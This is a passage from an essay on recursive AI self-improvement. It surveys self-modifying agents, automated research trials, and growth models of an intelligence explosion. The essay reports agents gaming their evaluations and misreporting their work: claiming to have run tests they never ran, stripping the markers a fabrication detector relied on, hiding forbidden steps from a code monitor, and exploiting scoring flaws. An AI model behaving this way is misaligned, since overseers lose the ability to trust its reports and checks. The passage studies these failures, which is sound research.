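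Neither result accounts for filtering, which also protects against model collapse. STaR trains only on model output that passes a check against answers from outside the model. Filtering doesn't guarantee variety, as the narrowing range of solutions after reinforcement learning showed. But model collapse is an argument against recycling unchecked output, and laboratories can avoid most of it by checking their synthetic data and keeping their human data.

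### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody has built a useful one, because such proofs are out of reach for realistic programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with a single coding agent, whose model never changes, and builds up an archive of variants:

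1. The software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it.
3. The resulting child attempts a set of coding tasks.
4. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents matters because a change that lowers the score now may allow a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started generating several solutions and choosing among them. SWE-bench has the flaws described earlier, but the model was the same at the start and the end, so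 the gain must come from the harness.

Some of the system's agents also cheated by claiming to have run tests that they had never run. The researchers then used the loop to try to reduce such fabrications, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector used to find fabrications.

#### A research agent that edits research agents

Weco AI, which sells an automated research agent, has used AI to improve its own product. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version only if it does better. The research agent is shown one set of scores while it works, but the outer loop judges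 it on a hidden set, which makes it harder for a version to be kept because it gamed the visible scores.

Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. The first run was probably lucky, since two more runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

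These are good results for a loop of this kind, though the company was testing its own technology. But in the main run, the engineers had built the agent that did the rewriting, and it never changed. When Srikanth and colleagues put a discovered agent in that role, it kept finding improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it was any better at finding them than the engineers' agent. AIDE² is therefore evidence that an agent can improve a research agent, but much weaker evidence that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

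Other recent systems try to keep fewer parts fixed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Huxley Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by estimating how good their descendants will be, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) lets the evaluators change along with the agents.

### Searching for better algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs that other systems use. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any new version. AlphaEvolve takes a successful earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, with a few others as examples. Gemini models suggest edits to the chosen version, the scoring program runs the edited version, and AlphaEvolve stores the result in the database. The cycle can repeat thousands of times.

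Google reports two savings in its own operations. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. The second saving comes from a faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which Gemini helped find. It sped up one important routine in Gemini's own training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%.

Making the routine 23% faster cut total training time by only 1% because the routine was a small part of training. A 23% speedup reduces a routine's running time by about 19%, so a 1% overall saving means the routine took up only about 5% of training time. Even if it ran instantly, it would have saved only about 5%. At Google's scale, a 1% saving is still worth a lot of money, and Google says the search took days instead of months of engineering work.

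AlphaEvolve works only if a program can score each attempt, and it works well only if scoring takes little time and compute. Engineers can test a matrix routine in seconds, but to find out for certain whether a change to pre-training helps a frontier model, they would have to train one. Someone also has to choose the problem and write the scoring program.

### Automated research on open questions

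Automated research would give those tasks to AI as well. Several groups have had AI systems write whole papers, with limited success. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts using a team of six agents. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a venue for AI authors.

An accepted paper is weak evidence that an AI system can do good research. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a different committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. AI can also produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones that are accepted.

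#### The shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that wasn't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. Researchers who had written that paper, and had spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's work.

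They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other, led from the University of Toronto, was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. The agent had $3,000 for model use, a separate GPU budget, full web access, and six days, including a 24-hour extension. It could request reviews from several AI tools and from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. People intervened to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

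The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the table paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents had started well. Their literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who noted that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

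The agents' problems began when their first experiments failed. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours using small tests, and then argued that no such detector was possible. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, pointed out that a few failed signals don't show that no signal exists.

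The copy of the model that reviewed finished drafts accepted none in about 15 rounds, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better study. They gave too much weight to the one outside tool that rated their early drafts favorably. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unused, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

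Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's mistakes. The new agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing its best one properly. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes to data. Otherwise it made nearly all the same mistakes.

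Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they already thought runaway self-improvement unlikely. These limitations don't seem enough to explain such low scores. However, newer models have since come out, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The study is best read as a description of how mid-2026 agents fail at research, and it may soon be out of date.

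### Research with a score to beat

AI agents do better on tasks with a numerical goal. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One record introduced Muon, a training method that developers of much larger models have since adopted. Four records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, although one agent found a setting that the code had silently ignored for months.

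#### What a 1% gain costs

METR then compared the cost of human and AI progress. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model suggested that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR (2026) ran six models on the March 2026 code, spending up to about $10,000 on each, and calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which the agent achieves more than a person would for the same money.

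GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains were noise, which vanished when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 did best with a gain of about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4%. The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
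| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because experiments made up 70% to 90% of their costs in most runs, while METR did not count what people spent on computing. But cheaper experiments would not have given the agents better ideas. METR compares the agents to apple-pickers who can reach only the lower branches and quickly pick them clean, after which spending more hardly helps.

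Some of the gains were also of little use. One agent stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target, and another froze part of the network just before training ended. The contest's maintainer would have rejected both changes as brittle. He called much of the rest "mostly fiddling with knobs", but judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that newer models could do better, and there is some evidence that they do. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks 18 models on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. The starting program needs 3,290 training steps, and the human record is 2,600, which no model on the list has beaten. GPT-5.5 got down to 3,234 steps, Opus 4.8 to 3,018 and Claude Fable 5 to 2,726, which closes 82% of the gap.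 Fable 5 had reached only 3,010 after its first day and kept improving for more than a week, so it could apparently find harder improvements than its predecessors, though it might also have seen some of the human solutions in training.

#### Automated alignment researchers

The most successful case is Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that make small models behave better. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submit it for scoring.

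The researchers made the score hard to cheat. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions. The total was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 0% on a third would score zero, not the 60% an ordinary average would give. A method also failed if it made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. A monitoring model read all the code before it ran, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden until the end.

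The agents improved all ten behaviours, closing between 26% of the gap (flattery) and 96% (exploiting flaws in a reward). The best methods also worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Anthropic had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. These results cover only the ten behaviours in the study, and nobody tested whether the gains would persist after further reinforcement learning.

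The agents also outperformed 28 human safety researchers, though the conditions favored the agents. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the researchers' methods. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents made more than 150 attempts. Most of what the agents proposed was also familiar. For flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic-backed study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports that agents outperformed people on a research problem with a measurable goal.

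Even with all the safeguards in place, the monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step.

### How much the verifier explains

These cases suggest that a loop works well when results are easy to check and the check is reliable. In their survey, Chen and colleagues similarly find that self-improvement is stronger where the verifier is stronger. They rank verifiers from formal proof, the strongest, down to a model's evaluation of its own output.

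The pattern may be partly a selection effect, though. Researchers build loops for tasks they can score, and without a score it is hard to show that a loop has improved anything. The failures in the shadow evaluations are more informative because experts judged the results.

A good verifier isn't enough either. In the NanoGPT speedrun, anyone can check a result in minutes, and repeated runs remove the noise, yet the agents in METR's test soon ran out of useful ideas. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers kept identifying real weaknesses, but the agents didn't know what to do about them. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good those reviewers were, because there was no good paper to judge, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

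A weak verifier doesn't always lead to cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their experiments, and the agents dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them. Most of the cheating described here happened when agents were graded by an exact score with a flaw they could exploit. Without such a score, the agents stalled. Cheating can also decline during a run. On a type of task that AIDE² had not used for selection, the rate at which its agents exploited scoring flaws fell from 55% to 32% over the run, perhaps because the outer loop had judged them on hidden results.

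Recursa, which Zhu and colleagues tested on a simulated law firm, is the best evidence that a verifier doesn't have to be formal. Legal answers have no proof checker, but a language model with a marking scheme gave good enough feedback for the system to improve on new tasks. This improves the outlook for fields like law and medicine, where experts can write down what a good answer contains. A marking scheme helps less with choosing a research question, because nobody can write one until they know what would count as progress. Chen and colleagues treat this choice as a separate problem from verification, and the shadow evaluations didn't test it because people had picked the questions.

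### Theoretical barriers

Some theorists argue that self-improvement has limits that better engineering can't remove. Zhang and colleagues build on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equal or better ones. They propose a similar threshold for AI. To keep improving without outside help, a system would need an adequate description of its own workings and the ability to simulate itself and predict the effects of changes. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs with access to their own code can exist, but Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that today's language models have anything like complete access to their own weights.

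Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis, and the practical cases give reasons to doubt that it matters much. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its harness without understanding its model's weights. People also train better models every year without understanding the weights of the old ones. Zhang and colleagues can correctly reply that these loops depend on benchmarks and designs supplied by people, but a loop that depends on people in this way can still be very powerful.

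They also prove that improvement is undecidable in general: no program can correctly tell, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. The usual proof of such a result links the question to the halting problem. Take any program P, and consider a modification that first runs P and then, if P finishes, does the system's job better. The modification is an improvement only if P finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will finish. The result is correct, but it doesn't rule out progress. It applies equally to human engineers, who get by with tests and accept that they will sometimes be wrong.

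Information theory also sets a limit, because processing data can't add information about the world that the data did not contain. A model that trains only on its own output can't discover the melting point of an alloy that no one has measured, but it can work out what its information implies. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself, because the rules determine which moves are good. Mathematics and much of algorithm design are like chess in this way. Finding out how a new training method affects a large model is more like measuring the alloy's melting point, and an automated laboratory would have to pay for the experiment and wait for the result.

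## When a self-improvement loop accelerates and when it fades

Improving an AI system makes it better at research, which makes the next improvement easier. But it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Most models of self-improvement compare these two effects using the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research.

### The simplest model

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level that AI has reached, and g is its growth rate. A is easiest to think of as the efficiency of algorithms, which doubles when a given ability takes half as much computing power. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort, usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes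 as A rises. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate.

With constant effort, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Laboratories have avoided this so far by adding researchers and chips every year. If AI does the research, effort can grow with A instead. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the reason: when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A, and counting the fixed number of chips as part of c, gives

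g = c · A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller, so even a fully automated laboratory could slow down. In the table, the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| | λ = 0.5, β = 1 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.41 times | the same | 0.93 times |
| Fifth doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
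| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 75 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |

The accelerating case would be hard to recognise at first. After three doublings it is less than three months ahead of steady growth, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in any existing measure of AI progress.

Its doubling times add up to just under 15 years, after which A would be infinite. Forethought traces this result to the assumption that improvement is continuous. But designing, training and testing each new system takes time. If each cycle takes at least a month, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so A stays finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each cycle can multiply A by more than the last one did. A minimum cycle time therefore rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense of infinite capability, but still allows a thousandfold gain in a few years.

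### A rough calibration

In practice AI does only part of the research, and a better model doesn't raise research effort by a fixed proportion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three links. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

- **Return to research:** how much more efficient algorithms eventually become with more research effort. In the simple model this is λ/β.
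- **Usefulness for research:** how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- **Effect on capability:** how much more capable AI becomes with more efficient algorithms.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three is above 1.

When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which rises by about 15 points when training compute increases tenfold. Gaining one point therefore requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which take about 15% more research effort to develop. The loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least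 that much, which is enough to produce the next point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% a point, compounded, which makes the product of the three links about 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

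A loop with a strength of 0.6 still amplifies progress from other sources. One point of that progress leads to another 0.6 points, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. But progress fades if people and hardware stop adding to it.

#### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough. They think the fourfold gain is probably too high because it comes from the staff's own estimates. Faster engineering also speeds up only part of research. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, above the threshold.

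The return to research is uncertain too. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows the result of the same formula for each estimate, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency a year | Return to research | Required rise in effort per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, pre-training) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.2 |
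| 2.5-fold (frontier models, pre-training) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold (all stages, 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.2 |

The highest estimate implies that the loop is already self-sustaining. But that estimate may be inconsistent with the assumption that effort only triples, because laboratories have recently put far more computing power into AI that helps with research. If effort has grown faster, the return is lower. The calibration is therefore decent evidence that the loop is not far above the threshold, but weak evidence about whether it is above or below.

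Even a loop above the threshold might accelerate only for a while. If AI can improve only some parts of training, the other parts limit the total gain, as with the matrix routine that AlphaEvolve sped up. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that stall until AI can improve the parts holding growth back. In a METR note on the paper, two of them write that they don't find the evidence for any particular limit overwhelming and so can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

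### A threshold like an epidemic's

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* arrives at a similar condition by asking whether a small gain grows or shrinks as it passes through successive development cycles. Its reproduction number is

R_AI = χ · a / σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that potential that survives testing, integration and training. σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress at the frontier gets harder. With capability on a logarithmic scale, χ·a corresponds to λ in the simple model, and σ corresponds to β. The reproduction number is then 0.5 in the fading case and 1.2 in the accelerating one.

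In this model, more money or staff can speed up progress without moving the loop closer to the threshold. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Salvaggio reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year, mostly because of AI. A loop below the threshold could also produce that speedup.

Delay also limits how fast gains can compound. Even with more research effort, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R_AI per development cycle. If R_AI is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain needs almost two years to double.

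Burtsev then simulates progress towards a fixed limit, placing AGI at 50% of that limit and superintelligence at 80%. He chooses a pace that, without feedback, would reach AGI in 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys. The other values are illustrative, so the dates aren't forecasts.

| Recursive gain, a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
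| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

For planning, the strength of the loop matters more than whether it is self-sustaining, and there is no dramatic change when R_AI passes 1. In the third scenario, R_AI barely exceeds 1 and drops back below it well before AGI, yet the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 12 years instead of 72. Even the loop that never reaches the threshold cuts 19 years from the 72.

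The model also allows for laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.25 from each of the other two. The group's reproduction number is then 1.1, which is above the threshold even though no laboratory is above it on its own. Someone who measured only one laboratory could miss this.

### Naam's estimate and the choice of scale

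Naam calculates from current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly and eventually to do research autonomously, but thinks returns would keep diminishing even then. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues instead that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

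Naam's figure implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with about 0.6 in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. The fourfold gain in productivity could be an overestimate, which would help explain the gap. If the other inputs are right, a loop as weak as Naam's would mean that AI had raised research productivity by only about 30% to 65%. An overestimate of that size is plausible, since the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

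One objection to such estimates is that the choice of axes can create or remove diminishing returns. Forethought gives the example of Elo ratings in chess, which are logarithms of a player's strength. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising tenfold each decade. The same problem applies to Epoch's index, which has been rising by about 14 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the index as their measure of capability, and on that scale the same record shows exponential growth.

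However, the choice of scale doesn't change the strength of the whole loop. If a new scale doubles every measured gain in capability, the measured effect of research on capability doubles, the measured effect of capability on research halves, and their product stays the same. The objection is therefore stronger against a chart of one link than against an estimate for the whole loop, such as Naam's. It also applies to anyone who takes a steep curve as proof of an explosion.

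#### Do more agents help?

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam in effect examines λ. He finds that running many agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. A hundred times as many agents make progress ten times as fast if λ is 0.5, but only 1.6 times as fast if it is 0.1.

Naam acknowledges that there is little experimental evidence. Proponents can also reply that AI research may not depend on a few very hard problems. According to *From AGI to ASI*, past gains in efficiency came largely from many small changes, and agents could look for many such changes separately.

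### Lambert's lossy loop

Nathan Lambert argues on Interconnects that self-improvement is real but weakens as the work becomes more complex. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Lambert expects more agents and computing power to bring more repetition and waste, and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

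Lambert's main example is that an agent can improve a model's score, such as by lowering its loss, without making the model more useful. In the training after pre-training, he says, more than 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that quickly achieves the rest has therefore done much less of the work than its score suggests.

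In Burtsev's terms, Lambert expects χ to stay low. If an improvement has to pass through four stages and each preserves 80% of its value, only 41% remains, so the original gain has to be about 2.4 times as strong as the growing difficulty to break even. Lambert doesn't estimate these losses, and better agents might reduce them, such as by testing a change against many measures at once. The straight-line progress he expects could also still bring large gains. Epoch's index has risen in nearly a straight line since 2024, and over that time AI has gone from struggling with research mathematics to solving almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

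### What could hold the loop back

Experiments are the most immediate constraint, because researchers who think faster still have to wait for results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. However, better researchers can learn more from each experiment and run smaller ones, and more efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power, using data from four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

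Computing power for the final training run could be a separate limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues have found that new algorithms help large models more than small ones, so some of the gains credited to better algorithms may depend on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, so further research on algorithms doesn't help without more training compute.

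Proponents reply that better AI earns money, which companies can spend on more chips. This second loop is already running inside AI companies, but it is slower because new data centres need power, construction and local consent. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

Collecting real-world data may be even harder to speed up. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce human experts. For example, an environment that teaches models to resist prompt injection requires people who are very good at attacking models. Tom Reed expects many such small delays to lengthen a take-off by several years. Models can generate their own practice material, but skeptics point out that models don't understand messy situations well enough to simulate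 them.

Tom Davidson replies that an AI that had mastered AI research, law and drug discovery through simulated practice would probably have found a general way to learn, and would then need only a little human data to confirm that it worked. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he expects the market to supply what is needed. His argument is reasonable for data that money can buy, but less convincing for experience that takes years to accumulate, such as knowing how to run a company through several decades.

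The shadow evaluations most clearly exposed a lack of research judgement, or "taste". Agents could run hundreds of experiments but couldn't redesign a failing study. Reed doubts that even a very good automated researcher would help much in finding new paradigms. But judgement seems to be improving. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Agents can also make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas, but that takes more experiments and computing power, so a shortage of any of the three makes the other shortages worse.

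Cunningham and colleagues add that a system without such judgement might still discover a much better learning algorithm while trying to improve a benchmark score, and so turn narrow progress into broad progress.

### Measuring λ and β

Data from a period of steady growth can show only the ratio of λ to β. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the two exponents are equal, but they could both be 0.2 or both be 0.8. To estimate the ratio more precisely, outsiders would need to know how much computing power laboratories have used to train models since 2024, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI used for research. Laboratories have published almost nothing about how much they spend on AI for research.

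Measuring λ itself requires changing the amount of effort while the state of the art stays the same. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams twice the staff and computing power. If their progress sped up by 41%, λ would be 0.5, and with a ratio of 1, β would also be 0.5. This trial would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives. Laboratories could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

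These numbers would still not measure how much a more capable model adds to research, which is the least certain link. A laboratory could measure this by giving some teams the new model and others the old one, then comparing what they discover rather than how much code they write. It would have to repeat the trial with each generation of models, because AI has probably been getting more useful for research. If progress accelerates, past growth rates will also become a worse guide to λ/β, because estimating the ratio from them assumes steady growth.

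## How much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories

No laboratory appears to have published such a trial. Companies have instead released figures on how much code their models write and how much faster their employees feel they work, and in November 2026 METR estimated how quickly one company's models are improving. For Anthropic in October 2026, the figures range from about 2 to about 12. They measure different things, so the range need not mean that anyone is misreporting.

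### Code, productivity and progress

Code volume is the easiest of these quantities to count but the hardest to interpret, because it rises when agents write longer programs than people would, or programs that nobody would otherwise have written. The share of code that AI writes is an even worse measure of speed. If Claude wrote exactly the programs that engineers would have written anyway, its share could reach 80% without any increase in output.

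Self-reported productivity is a person's guess at how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. People have to imagine work that never happened, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. The guess also leaves out the time a person spent waiting for other things.

The pace of progress, meaning how fast new models gain ability, is what matters for self-improvement. It depends on experiments and computing power as well as people, and it usually rises less than research effort does. In the growth model, if the return to effort (λ) is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

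A hypothetical project shows how much these quantities can differ. It takes 100 hours without AI, and AI makes one or two of its stages ten times faster.

| Stage | Hours without AI | Coding 10 times faster | Coding and analysis 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and planning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing code | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Waiting for experiments | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Analysing results | 20 | 20 | 2 |
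| Total | 100 | 73 | 55 |
| Speed-up of the researcher's own work | | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Speed-up of the project | | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In the last column, a researcher who was asked how much AI helps could truthfully answer 10, 4 or 1.8, depending on whether she was thinking of the coding, her own working hours or the whole project. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

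where s is the share of the time that a stage used to take and k is how many times faster it has become. Even if coding took no time at all, a project in which it used to take 30% of the time would go only 1.43 times as fast.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same projects, but they don't. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments never happened when they took a day or two to set up, and that people now test many more ideas with AI's help. Measuring the time saved on existing projects misses this benefit. However, the benefit depends on having the computing power to run the extra experiments, and many of the ideas people used to skip may not have been worth testing.

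### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, accepts that this does not mean eight times as much research, but argues that one can still infer a good deal about research from the increase.

If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every project needed a fixed amount of code, then eliminating coding time could at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code means that researchers are using more code per project than before. If they use more because it is useful, and each line is as good and as concise as it used to be, then in every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. For example, if research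 output is the geometric mean of code and other work, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

How much the extra code speeds up research depends on how useful it is. Outside the laboratories, Demirer and colleagues found that a huge increase in code led to only a modest increase in releases, and in the simplified version of their model, eight times as much code raises output by only 26%. Kwa's reasoning suggests, in reply, that people would not produce so much code if it brought so little benefit. But that holds only if producing code still takes them some effort, and using an agent takes very little. Kwa presents the argument as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with a large gain in research but isn't enough to establish one.

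### Anthropic's figures and its risk reports

Anthropic's best-known figures, such as Claude's share of more than 80% of merged code, also cover only parts of the work. By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

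Claude also made training code run 52 times faster in a test. This is an impressive result for one kind of engineering, but if that code took a tenth of a project's time, the speed-up would save slightly less than a tenth of the total. Google's gain from AlphaEvolve was likewise smaller when measured against total training time.

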